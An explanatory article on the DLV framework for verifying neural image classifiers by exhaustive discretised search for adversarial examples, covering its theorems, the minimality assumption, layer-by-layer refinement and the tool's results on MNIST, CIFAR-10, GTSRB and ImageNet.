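# Exhaustive discretised search for misclassifications as a way to verify image classifiers

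## What does it mean to verify an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from labelled pictures instead of following rules written by a programmer. Verifying a classifier means proving that a stated property holds for every input the property covers. Ordinary evaluation only measures how often the classifier is right on a sample.

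The property researchers have studied most is stability, meaning that small changes to a picture should not change its label. A blunt way to check this is to take one picture, decide which altered versions should keep its label, reduce those to a finite set, and run the classifier on every member. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) built a verification framework around this kind of search in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*.

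### Pictures as lists of numbers

A digital picture is a grid of pixels. A grey pixel is one number and a colour pixel is three (red, green and blue). Each number usually takes 8 bits, so it is a whole number from 0 to 255. Listing the numbers in a fixed order turns the picture into a list in which each place is one input dimension. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard dataset in this field, are 28 × 28 grey images and so have 784 dimensions. A 32 × 32 colour image, the size in the CIFAR-10 dataset, has 3,072, and a 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528. Many programs first divide every value by 255, so the values lie between 0 and 1 and a change of one brightness level becomes about 0.004.

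A neural network turns this list into a label through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example network small enough to work through by hand. For the input (0, 1), the three units of its first hidden layer compute the sums 1, −2 and 1, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 1. From these, the next layer computes the sums 3, −2 and 8 and passes on 3, 0 and 8.

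The last layer has one unit per class, which outputs that class's score, and the label is the class with the highest score. Many networks finish with softmax, which rescales the scores into probabilities without changing their order. The margin is the gap between the chosen class's score and the runner-up's, and the label flips when a change to the input pushes that gap below zero.

Real networks do the same arithmetic, but much more of it. Huang and colleagues (2016) describe a small network for classifying handwritten digits that has more than 60,000 real-valued parameters and 21,632 units in its first layer. We can still find the output for any single picture by running the network, but it is harder to establish a claim about many pictures at once.

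### What there is to prove

In the rest of computing, verification begins with a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. A sorting routine, for example, must return the same items in ascending order. Bollig points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) that a specification for an animal classifier would have to state mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could write that down would probably not need the network. Albarghouthi makes the same observation in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), and is among those who think specification is harder than verification.

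Researchers therefore settled for a partial specification. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) explains that nobody had characterised the set of images on which a perception network should behave correctly, so researchers worked on properties that do not need such a set. They required a classifier to give the same label to every image close to one whose label is trusted. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls this practice "data as specification", because most work specifies correct behaviour only through labelled images and their neighbourhoods.

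Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that accurate networks can fail even this modest demand. They took correctly classified pictures and looked for the smallest change that would make the network give a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. Finding the smallest change exactly is hard, so they used an approximate optimisation method. It succeeded for every network and every picture they tried, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye. For AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, they displayed randomly chosen photographs that the network had labelled correctly, each beside a near-identical copy that it labelled "ostrich".

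They named such inputs adversarial examples. Here the term means any input in the region around a picture that the classifier labels differently from the picture, whether or not an adversary was involved.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation based on the number of input dimensions. A unit computes a weighted sum of its n inputs. Shifting each input by a tiny amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, raises the sum. If the weights have average magnitude m, the total increase is εmn, so it grows with n even though each input changes by only ε. For equal ε and m, the sum can change 192 times as much for a 224 × 224 colour photograph as for an MNIST digit.

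They changed the label that GoogLeNet, another photograph classifier, gave to an image by using shifts of 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit picture on that network's input scale. A camera or file format discards anything finer than that bit, so they argue that a classifier has no good reason to react to it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows that the problem remains after a decade of further attacks and defences.

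### Regions and distances

The region is the set of altered versions that count as "close to it". Huang and colleagues let the user choose the region, assuming that a human would give every image in it the same label as the original. The usual choice is a norm ball, which contains all inputs within a fixed distance of the original. Four ways of measuring distance are common, and a picture of two grey pixels is enough to show how they differ. Suppose the original is (100, 150) and the altered version is (103, 146), so one pixel has gone up by 3 and the other down by 4.

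| Norm | What it measures | Distance in the example | Shape of the ball for two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed values | 2 | a cross, if the limit is one change |
| L1 | sum of the sizes of the changes | 7 | a diamond |
| L2 | straight-line distance: the square root of the summed squares | 5 | a disc |
| L∞ | largest single change | 4 | a square |

(L0 is a norm only by courtesy, because doubling every change leaves the count where it was. For colour pictures it may count changed pixels or changed values, and one has to check which.)

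The L1, L2 and L∞ distances between two images can differ more as the number of dimensions grows. If every value in a 784-value image shifts by 4 levels, the L∞ distance is 4, the L2 distance is 112 and the L1 distance is 3,136. A radius is therefore meaningful only when the norm is specified, and the norm also determines which changes are allowed. A small L∞ ball allows slight changes to every pixel, while a small L0 ball allows a few pixels to change completely and fixes the rest. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), most verifiers work on L∞ balls, one at a time.

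A classifier f is pointwise robust at a picture x if it gives every input in the region around x the same label as x, that is, if f(y) = f(x) for all y in the region. Many papers call this property local robustness. A single adversarial example in the region shows that the classifier is not robust at x.

Pointwise robustness concerns only whether the label stays constant around one picture, so a program that answered "cat" to every input would be pointwise robust everywhere. It therefore makes sense to start from pictures that the network labels correctly. Whether a norm ball is the right region to consider is also disputed. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) found no consensus even on what should count as robustness.

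### Testing and verification

Testing some of the images in a region cannot guarantee how the classifier handles the rest, as Goodfellow and Papernot explain in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. If a tester tries 1,000 altered pictures and the classifier mislabels three of them, the region contains at least three adversarial examples. Testing therefore gives only a lower limit on the number of failures, while a guarantee requires an upper limit, ideally zero. A test run that finds no failures gives a lower limit of zero, which rules nothing out. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

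Random trials are an especially poor way to verify a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to MNIST pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units made no errors. Smaller, crafted changes with an average size of 0.065 reduced the same network's accuracy to zero. A tester who relied on noise would therefore have passed it. Better attacks make a better test, but still not a conclusive one, because, as Goodfellow and Papernot note, a model that withstands a quick attack may fail against a slower one that runs a full optimisation.

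A verifier takes a network, an image and a region, and returns safe, unsafe or unknown. It has to cover the images in the region that nobody has tested. Goodfellow and Papernot credit Pulina and Tacchella with the first such system, from 2010. Pulina and Tacchella demonstrated it only on networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units.

A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe region safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Completeness can also be easy to achieve, depending on the definition. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) requires only that a complete verifier answer "safe" whenever the region is safe. The paper points out that an ordinary attack meets this definition if it reports "safe" whenever it finds no misclassification.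 Such an attack recognises every safe region, but it may also declare any number of unsafe regions safe.

Falsification means showing that a region is unsafe by producing an adversarial example. Anyone can easily check the result by running the network on that input. A claim that a region is safe can't be checked this way. The rules of the annual competition for verification tools reflect this difference, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A correct answer of either kind earns ten points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample. After seven years of the competition, the organisers still call neural network verification an open problem.

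### Too many points to try

Exhaustive search seems to avoid the weakness of testing. If a region contained finitely many images, running the classifier on every one would amount to a proof, because it would find every failure in the region.

But a norm ball is usually defined to contain every real-valued input within its radius, so it is infinite. The mathematical model of a network accepts any real numbers as input, including values between the whole brightness levels. With an L∞ radius of 4 around the two-pixel picture, each pixel can take nine whole levels, so the region contains 81 whole-level pictures. If real values are allowed, there are infinitely many between 100 and 101 alone, and they are uncountable, meaning that no list, even an endless one, can include them all.

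Huang and colleagues identify this as the main challenge for verification, so their framework discretises the region before searching it. A procedure that tries inputs one at a time can never check every point in the original region.

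## How does the method make the search finite?

Huang and colleagues discretise the region by selecting the points reachable from the original image in fixed steps, and run the network on each one. Even if every point keeps the original label, the network could still misclassify an image that lies between them. They rule this out by assuming that the steps have a property they call minimality. The rest of the framework arranges the steps so that they cover the whole region.

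### A region at every layer

The search can run on the image itself or on the numbers inside the network. For an image x, each layer k outputs a list of numbers called its activation, written aₖ. Layer 0 is the input, so a₀ is the image. In the survey's hand-worked network, the activation after two layers is (3, 0, 8).

The region ηₖ surrounds aₖ. A network N is safe at x for that region if every activation in it leads to the same label as x, which Huang and colleagues write as N, ηₖ ⊨ x. At layer 0, this is pointwise robustness. At a deeper layer, it is a claim about activations inside the network, and turning it into a claim about images requires further conditions.

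Their assumption that a human would give the whole region one label is stranger for a hidden layer, because no one can look at thousands of activations and judge whether they still represent a 7. They concede that even for images, such a region may be impossible to define precisely. They search the hidden layers anyway because researchers believe that deep networks gradually turn images into a form in which simple boundaries separate the classes.

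### Steps and boxes

A manipulation δ is a permitted step from one activation to another. Huang and colleagues intend these steps to model changes such as scratches, bad camera angles and weather, and the user chooses which ones to allow. They represent each step as a box, or hyper-rectangle, with its start and end at opposite corners.

In the earlier example of a picture with two grey pixels, (100, 150), a step that raises the first pixel by 2 and lowers the second by 2 leads to (102, 148). The step's box contains every pair whose first value lies between 100 and 102 and whose second lies between 148 and 150. With more dimensions, the box has one such interval for each. If the step does not change a dimension, the interval for that dimension has zero width.

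The box contains many pairs besides the two pictures at the ends of the step, including (102, 150) and (100.7, 149.2). No 8-bit file could store the second pair.

A set of steps from a given point is valid if the point lies strictly inside the union of their boxes. From (100, 150), the four steps that change both pixels by 2, up or down, are valid because their boxes are four squares that meet at that point and surround it. Four steps that change only one pixel each are not valid on their own, because their boxes are line segments that form a cross, and any slight diagonal change from the point leaves the cross.

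A valid set therefore needs at least one step for every combination of up and down across the dimensions. That means at least four steps in two dimensions, eight in three, and 2ᵈ in d. The DLV tool also includes steps that leave some dimensions unchanged, for a total of 3ᵈ − 1, or eight in two dimensions.

Validity ensures that the boxes leave no gaps around a point, but it doesn't ensure that the label is constant inside a box. Huang and colleagues therefore also need minimality, which ensures that checking the two ends of a step is enough to detect any change of label in its box. A step is minimal if every point in its box has the same label as at least one of its ends. If both ends are "cat", the whole box is "cat". If one end is "cat" and the other "dog", the box may contain both labels, but checking the ends reveals the change.

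### Ladders

A ladder is a chain of activations that starts at the original one. Each later activation comes from the previous one by a valid manipulation, and the ladder stops when the next step would leave the region. For the two-pixel picture with an L∞ radius of 4, one ladder runs from (100, 150) to (102, 148) to (104, 146). The next step would lead to (106, 144), which is outside the region.

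Several steps are possible from each point, so the ladders branch and together form a tree with the original activation at its root. Huang and colleagues place two conditions on this tree:

- The set of ladders is complete if every valid step from every point on a ladder appears as a branch.
- It is covering if the boxes of all these steps together contain the whole region.

Ordinary attacks do not meet the second condition. A gradient attack repeatedly changes an image in the direction that most increases the network's error, so it has only one possible step from each point. Its tree is therefore a single ladder, which does not cover a region.

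Many ladders in the tree pass through the same point, and the network's label for a point does not depend on the route to it, so a program only has to classify each point once. In the two-pixel example, with all eight steps of size 2, the ladders reach five values for each pixel and so 25 distinct pictures. These are grid inputs, meaning inputs that differ from the original by whole-number multiples of a fixed step in each dimension.

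The framework then counts how many times the label changes along each ladder. A ladder whose points are labelled "cat", "cat", "dog" and "cat" has two changes. The total variation of a region is the largest count on any of its ladders, an idea Huang and colleagues adapt from the mathematics of functions of bounded variation. They call the region a 0-variation if no ladder has any changes. Every ladder starts at the original activation, so every point on every ladder in a 0-variation region has the original label.

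This gives a second, weaker notion of safety. The network N is safe at x with respect to the region ηₖ and the manipulations Δₖ, written N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x, if the region is a 0-variation for a complete and covering set of ladders. A computer can establish this by checking finitely many points.

### The two theorems

Theorem 1 links the two notions in the easy direction:

N, ηₖ ⊨ x implies N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x, for any set of manipulations Δₖ.

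By the theorem, if every point in the region has the original label, then so does every point on a ladder. So one change of label on a ladder is enough to show that the region is unsafe, however coarse the steps are.

Theorem 2 is the converse, and it has a condition:

N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x implies N, ηₖ ⊨ x, if the manipulations in Δₖ are minimal.

Because the ladders are covering, any point b in the region lies in the box of some step that starts at a point on a ladder. Because the ladders are complete, the point at the other end of that step is on a ladder too. The region is a 0-variation, so both ends have the original label. The step is minimal, so b must have the same label as at least one end, which is the original label.

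Only the last of these moves concerns a point that the search may never have visited. Without minimality, we know only that b lies in a box whose ends have the right label. The word "covering" can mislead here, because the boxes cover the whole region but the search runs the network only on their end points.

Huang and colleagues guarantee that the search finds an adversarial example if one exists, assuming minimality. The 2018 survey by Huang and colleagues repeats the guarantee in its summary of the framework without that condition. Anyone who knew the method only from that summary would wrongly think it sound for any choice of steps.

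### Is minimality a property of the step or of the network?

Despite the name, a larger step can be minimal when a smaller one is not. Take a classifier with one input between 0 and 1 that outputs "B" for inputs from 0.4 to 0.6 and "A" for all others. Steps of one half land on 0, 0.5 and 1, and 0.5 is classified as "B". Steps of one third land on 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, which are all classified as "A". The steps of one half are minimal everywhere, but the step from 0.33 to 0.67 is not minimal because it skips the inputs classified as "B".

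If the classifier changes so that its "B" strip runs only from 0.45 to 0.47, steps of one half miss it as well. A network needs just three ReLU units to make such a strip. The first starts a rise in the score for "B", the second turns the rise into a fall, and the third levels it off. Larger weights make the rise steeper and allow a narrower strip, so for real-valued inputs no fixed step is minimal for every network.

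Minimality therefore depends on the step, its starting point, and the location of the network's class boundaries, which makes it hard to check. For a step with "A" at both ends, minimality means that every point in the box is "A". Checking this is the original verification problem on a smaller region. For real-valued inputs, the framework in effect divides one problem into many smaller ones of the same kind and assumes the answer to each.

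Huang and colleagues don't hide this. They write that the size and complexity of deep networks generally make it intractable to determine whether a set of manipulations is minimal, and that computing minimal manipulations is not practical. (An upper limit on how fast the scores can change, a Lipschitz constant, would rule out very narrow strips and give a usable step size.)

The method works much better when pixel values are whole numbers. Nothing lies between brightness levels 100 and 101, so a step of one level in one pixel is minimal for any network. A diagonal step from (100, 150) to (101, 151) may not be minimal, because its box also contains (101, 150) and (100, 151), and the network could label either of those differently from the two ends. But a search that includes one-level steps in single pixels checks both of them anyway. It checks every whole-level picture in the region, so its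 result for those pictures needs no assumption about the network. In the two-pixel example, this means checking 81 pictures, compared with 25 for steps of 2.

Kwiatkowska (2018), one of the framework's authors, also gives unit steps as her example of minimal manipulations in her lecture on it, *Safety verification for deep neural networks*. Huang and colleagues call the search in unit steps "exhaustive, albeit impractical". Unit steps also have no clear counterpart in a hidden layer, where the activations are sums weighted by real numbers and have no natural unit.

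In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) objected that discretisation leaves gaps between the points. They wrote that a "safe" result holds only if the finite sets correctly represent the infinite ones, and that their own solver, which handles ReLU networks with real-valued inputs, could rule out irregularities between the points.

In a revised version of their paper, Huang and colleagues replied that the benefits of handling continuous spaces were not yet clear, because Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples, even without strange pockets. That may be right about most adversarial examples, but a verifier has to rule out all of them, including any in such pockets.

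### A search that misses

The paper's demonstration contains such a miss. Huang and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 points to decide whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve. The network has two inputs, three hidden layers of 20 ReLU units each and two outputs, and its accuracy is above 99%.

They took the input (3.59, 1.11) and allowed each coordinate to change by up to 1.0, so the region is a square:

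η₀ = [2.59, 4.59] × [0.11, 2.11]

The step is also 1.0. The eight manipulations lead to the four corners of the square and the midpoints of its sides, which makes nine points with the original input. The network gives all nine the same label, but other points in the square belong to the other class.

So N, η₀, Δ₀ ⊨ x is true and N, η₀ ⊨ x is false. By Theorem 2, at least one of the steps is therefore not minimal. The nine points divide the square into four smaller squares with sides of 1.0, and at least one of these contains points of the other class even though its four corners all have the same class.

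(The example demonstrates the search and doesn't necessarily expose a bad classifier. With accuracy above 99%, the network may well be right that part of the square lies on the other side of the curve. In that case the square was too large to begin with, since its members were supposed to share one true class.)

As a remedy, the framework repeats the search in the first hidden layer rather than using smaller steps in the same square.

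### Moving the search to the next layer

To move from layer k − 1 to layer k, we need a new region and a new set of steps, and both must relate properly to the old ones. Definition 6 deals with the region. Let φₖ be the function that layer k computes, and let ψₖ go the other way, from activations in layer k back to layer k − 1. The region ηₖ has to contain the activation of x, and when ψₖ maps it back, the result has to cover the old region:

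ηₖ₋₁ ⊆ ψₖ(ηₖ)

The new region may be too large in this sense, but never too small. If it is safe, the old one is safe too.

Under Definition 7, a step in layer k − 1 is refinable if a chain of valid steps in layer k connects the activations that layer k produces from its two ends. Δₖ is a refinement by layer if every valid step from every point in the layer k − 1 region is refinable. One long step in the image may become several short ones in the hidden layer, which adds new points to check.

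Theorem 3 uses this relation:

If Δₖ is a refinement by layer, then N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x implies N, ηₖ₋₁, Δₖ₋₁ ⊨ x.

If the label doesn't change along the chain, the first and last points have the same label. These points correspond to the two ends of the old step, so the old search would have found nothing either. The new search can find changes that the old search misses, because it also checks points in the middle of the chain.

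Huang and colleagues combine these results into a network of implications, with pointwise robustness of the image, N, η₀ ⊨ x, as the goal.

| If this is true | then so is this | on condition that |
|---|---|---|
| N, ηₖ ⊨ x | N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x | no condition (Theorem 1) |
| N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x | N, ηₖ ⊨ x | the manipulations in Δₖ are minimal (Theorem 2) |
| N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x | N, ηₖ₋₁, Δₖ₋₁ ⊨ x | Δₖ is a refinement by layer (Theorem 3) |
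| N, ηₖ ⊨ x | N, ηₖ₋₁ ⊨ x | ηₖ covers ηₖ₋₁ when mapped back (Definition 6) |

A finished search establishes a statement about the points on the ladders, and that statement depends on Δ, while the goal does not. Theorem 2 is the only result in the table that derives the goal from that statement, and it assumes minimality. If we search in a deeper layer, we still have to assume minimality, but at that layer instead.

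Definition 7 also does not require the steps to become finer, since a chain with a single step satisfies it. Huang and colleagues say that they cannot confirm minimality in theory and that refinement only partially counters the problem. They add that in discrete settings, refinement does not have to go below the unit step.

The full procedure starts at a layer the user chooses. It finds a region and a set of steps there, searches the ladders, and reports an adversarial example if a label changes. If no label changes, it reports that the network is safe for this region and these steps, then moves to the next layer with a new region and new steps that satisfy Definitions 6 and 7. It stops at a chosen layer or when time runs out.

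In the two-dimensional example, the tool picked units 17 and 19 of the 20 in the first hidden layer. It let the first vary by 3.6 in either direction and the second by 3.52. Huang and colleagues report that the new region and steps satisfy both definitions. Mapped back to the plane, the steps gave a different set of points from the original nine, and one point in the new set had the other label. N, η₁, Δ₁ ⊨ x is therefore false, because the search in the hidden layer found a misclassification that the search in the input layer had missed.

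Refinement succeeded here, but we could only recognise that afterwards. If the second search had also found nothing, we would still have had only a finite set of points with the same classification and no proof about the rest.

### Getting back to a picture

A failure found in a hidden layer may not correspond to a failure on an image in the original region. The hidden region may include activations that come only from images outside the original region, or from no image at all. In the example, two inputs determine all 20 activations in the first hidden layer, so most lists of 20 numbers do not come from any input.

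Kwiatkowska calls such counterexamples spurious and says they must be checked at the input layer. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey that reimplements many verification methods, accordingly describes DLV as a layer-by-layer search for potential counterexamples. The check is whether any input in η₀ produces the bad activation. If the user started at a hidden layer and never specified η₀, Huang and colleagues only check that some input produces the activation and gets a different label.

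The tool also uses this mapping back to find the label of a hidden activation. It works backwards one layer at a time until it has an input, then runs the network on that input. Several inputs may lead to the same activation, but the tool can use any of them, because the rest of the network receives identical numbers and so produces the same label.

ReLU complicates working backward through the network because an output of 0 could have come from any sum of zero or less. A positive output, such as 3, equals the sum before ReLU. For the activation (3, 0, 8) in the hand-worked network, the tool therefore needs three incoming numbers that make the first sum equal to 3, the second at most 0 and the third equal to 8. It passes these linear equations and inequalities to a solver.

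The solver is Z3, a general-purpose program for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver tries to find values that make a logical formula true, for example a formula about real numbers, or to show that no such values exist. Huang and colleagues use Z3 for this mapping when the layers are piecewise linear, such as ReLU layers. For sigmoid units, an older type with a smooth S-shaped curve, the tool applies the inverse function directly. They also use Z3 within a layer to check for 0-variation.

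Z3 also checks the relation between layers. Definition 7 requires that, for every activation in the old region and every step from it, the new layer has a suitable chain. The formula therefore contains both "for all" and "there exists", which makes this a harder kind of problem than finding one input. The search within a layer does not need the "for all".

Z3 helps choose the points and find inputs for them, rather than proving in one step that the whole network keeps its label on the region. The framework gets the labels by running the network on one input at a time. This is the main difference from the method of Katz and colleagues, whose solver works on an encoding of the full network and reasons about infinitely many inputs together. It is also why the framework is not tied to a particular activation function.

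Huang and colleagues found that requiring the chains to reach their targets exactly in the check between layers often made the steps so small that the search took too much computation. DLV therefore accepts chains that only come close to their targets.

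## What did the DLV tool check on real image classifiers?

Huang and colleagues implemented their framework in a Python program called DLV. A grid in hundreds or thousands of dimensions is finite but far too large to search, so they built in several shortcuts, including loose chains between layers. Every shortcut gives up something the theorems rely on, so a "safe" result from DLV means less than the theorems suggest.

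### The shortcuts

DLV varies only some of the activations in a layer. The user sets the maximum number to vary, and the tool picks those furthest from the layer's average. In a layer with the activations 0, 1, 1, 2 and 11, the average is 3, so the tool picks 11 first and 0 second. Huang and colleagues reasoned that extreme activations represent the most explicit knowledge about the picture, and that changing them is more likely to change the label. They also tried choosing activations by derivatives, which measure how strongly later values respond to a small change, but this worked less well in their experiments.

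That is a sensible way to hunt for failures. It gives us no grounds for thinking that the remaining dimensions are harmless.

Each chosen dimension can move up or down in fixed steps. For all the image networks, the step was 1.0 and the limit was one step, so a chosen unit could only keep its original activation or change it by 1.0 in either direction. When the search moves to the next layer, DLV picks, for each dimension it has varied, the most extreme of the units that receive input from that dimension. It then enlarges the new region until it covers the old one, as Definition 6 requires.

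Even three values per dimension give too many combinations to search, so DLV divides the chosen dimensions into groups, which Huang and colleagues call features. In their theory, a feature is something a person could point to, such as the red frame of a street sign, but in the image experiments it was any five of the chosen dimensions. They assumed that features are independent, which lets the tool search one group at a time instead of all the combinations together.

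The picture of two grey pixels, (100, 150), shows what this can miss. With a step of 2 and each pixel as its own feature, the search might vary the first pixel, carry the value 102 forward, and then vary the second pixel. It would never try (104, 146). If that is the only grid input with a different label, the search would miss it, although a full search of the 25 grid inputs would find it.

The order in which DLV searches the features also matters. Single-path search follows one fixed order, with the most prominent features first. Multi-path search explores many orders, and Huang and colleagues note that it may find adversarial examples closer to the original picture. They define it as an exhaustive search of all possible orders, but the tool uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples paths and returns more often to promising ones. In theory, this method is guaranteed to converge only with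 infinitely many samples.

The last shortcut is the precision ε, which sets how close a chain between layers must come to its target. DLV only requires that the target lie in the box of the chain's last step and that the two ends of that step be at most ε apart. Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for the two-dimensional example and to 1.0 for every image network.

This weakens Theorem 3, which carries a result from a deeper layer back to the layer before it. The target is a point the search has checked if the chain is exact, but if the chain is approximate, the target lies somewhere in a box and the search has checked only the two ends of the step. To conclude that the target has the right label, and so carry the result back a layer, we have to assume minimality again.

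### Digits, small photographs and road signs

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on four kinds of image classifier, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The table gives the settings and the times they reported for finding an adversarial example.

| Dataset | Picture size | Search began in | Most dimensions varied there | Time to find an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 28 × 28 | layer 1 | 150 | up to several minutes |
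| CIFAR-10 photographs | 32 × 32 | layer 1 | 500 | seconds to 20 minutes |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 32 × 32 | layer 1 | 1,000 | seconds to about 20 minutes |
| ImageNet photographs | 224 × 224 | layer 2 | 20,000 | not reported |

The MNIST network had 600,810 parameters, took half an hour to train, and had an accuracy above 99%. Its first layer has 21,632 dimensions, so a limit of 150 is about 0.7% of them. For most pictures, DLV changed the label by altering fewer than 100 dimensions, and for some, fewer than 30.

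When they tried a limit of 40 dimensions on the same network, the tool worked through every layer to the output and reported the network safe in each one. No other image experiment came closer to a finished verification. But 40 dimensions with three values each have 3⁴⁰ combinations, about 12 billion billion, and a laptop can't have run the network on all of them. The result therefore depends on the assumption that the features are independent.

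For CIFAR-10, the researchers used a network with 1,250,858 parameters that had taken more than 12 hours to train. To show how a region grows, they raised the limit for one picture from 25 dimensions to 145 in steps of 20. At each setting, they mapped a point near the edge of the region back to a picture. The network kept the same label for every picture until the last, which it classified as a truck. They also used a limit of 500 dimensions and showed 16 correctly classified photographs, each beside an altered version that the network misclassified. A human could see the alterations.

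Huang and colleagues used multi-path search on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 classes of sign. DLV took about 20 minutes to alter an image of a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30. The network's confidence was 1.0 for the original and 0.79 for the wrong answer. DLV took only seconds to get a speed limit of 80 classified as a speed limit of 30, with a confidence of 0.99. Huang and colleagues also found it easy to get a "go right" sign classified as "go straight".

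The ImageNet classifier was VGG16, a 16-layer network from a 2014 competition, with 138,357,544 parameters. DLV searched its second layer, which has 3,211,264 dimensions. The adversarial examples included a boxer classified as a Rhodesian ridgeback and a Great Pyrenees classified as a kuvasz, all breeds of dog. The label of one street sign changed to "bird house" after DLV altered 6,346 dimensions, or 0.2% of the layer. The tool reported another street sign safe for 20,000 dimensions, or 0.6%. Huang and colleagues suggested that changing the second sign's label would need more complex manipulations, with more dimensions.

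The code is public, but repeating these runs requires old software. In *DLV (Deep Learning Verification)*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues ask users to install Python 2.7 and version 1.2.2 of the neural network library Keras, because the tool does not work well with Keras 2.

### A comparison with two attacks

Huang and colleagues also compared DLV with two attacks that use gradients, which show how the network's output responds to small changes in each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel up or down by the same amount. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) estimates which pixels would most push the picture towards a chosen wrong class and changes only those.

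The first comparison of FGSM, JSMA and DLV used a single picture of a 7. FGSM needed a shift of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 before the network classified the digit as a 9. JSMA changed the classification to a 3 with an L2 distance of 0.17 and an L1 distance of 0.03. DLV, using multi-path search directly on the pixels, also reached a 3, with an L2 distance of 0.14 and an L1 distance of 0.02. JSMA follows a single path and missed this closer adversarial example, which DLV found by trying more paths, though doing so may take longer.

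(These distances can't be the plain L1 and L2, because L1 is never smaller than L2 for the same change. They fit averages over the pixels: the mean change, and the square root of the mean squared change. On that reading, JSMA's change amounts to flipping about 23 of the 784 pixels from one extreme to the other, and DLV's to about 15.)

The larger comparison used 500 randomly chosen MNIST pictures. DLV used single-path search in the first hidden layer, with three limits on the number of dimensions. The average distances cover only the pictures for which a method succeeded.

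| Method and setting | Success rate | Average L1 | Average L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, shift of 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| FGSM, shift of 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| FGSM, shift of 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| DLV, up to 75 dimensions | 52.3% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| DLV, up to 150 dimensions | 79% | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| DLV, up to 450 dimensions | 98% | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| JSMA, pixel changes of 0.1 | 92% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
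| JSMA, pixel changes of 0.4 | 99% | 0.02 | 0.11 |

At success rates near 98%, JSMA needed the smallest changes and FGSM the largest, with DLV in between. FGSM was the fastest. DLV took one to two minutes per picture and JSMA about ten, but JSMA used that time to search for a misclassification into each of the ten classes, so Huang and colleagues consider the speeds of DLV and JSMA similar.

As an attack, DLV was respectable but not the best of the three. For it to be more than an attack, its failure to find an adversarial example must be evidence that the network is robust, and the table is discouraging on this point. The success rate rose from 52.3% at the lowest limit, 75 dimensions, to 98% at the highest, 450. So for at least 45.7% of the pictures, DLV found no adversarial example within 75 dimensions but found one within 450. For those pictures, the first result reflected the limit the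 user had set and gave little information about whether the network was robust.

### Would DLV find every misclassification?

Huang and colleagues list "a guarantee that a misclassification is found if it exists" among the distinctive features of their framework. Theorem 2 supports this when the manipulations are minimal and the ladders are searched in full. They did not show that these conditions held for any of the image networks.

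The searches in the first table took steps of 1.0 in hidden layers. Activations there are real numbers, unlike pixels, whose discreteness Huang and colleagues use to justify discretisation. If a unit's activation is 2.3, DLV tries 1.3 and 3.3, but nobody has shown that the label stays the same between these values. In the two-dimensional example, steps of 1.0 jumped over part of another class.

Starting in a hidden layer also makes the result a claim about activations instead of pictures. The framework's goal is to show N, η₀ ⊨ x, where η₀ is a region of pictures. The MNIST result with 40 dimensions covers the hidden layers and the output, but Huang and colleagues specified no η₀ for that search, so Definition 6 has no input region to connect to the first hidden layer. We therefore know which activations DLV was allowed to vary, but not which altered digits the network will still classify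 correctly.

DLV also did not try to vary most of the activations. In 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot credited Huang and colleagues with a system that scaled to ImageNet classifiers, but objected that it relies on assumptions, for example that only some of the hidden units are relevant to each input. The search could therefore miss an adversarial example that works through a unit assumed to be irrelevant. Goodfellow and Papernot concluded that the system could no longer provide an absolute guarantee that no adversarial examples exist.

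Huang and colleagues declare a network safe only "for the given parameters", which include the choice of dimensions. The MNIST guarantee can therefore be read as excluding the 21,482 units that the search did not select, in which case those units can't make it false. But a guarantee read this way covers very little. Someone who alters a picture changes its pixels, and the 784 pixels between them feed all 21,632 units. That person has no reason to change only the 150 units that DLV selected, and usually no way to do it.

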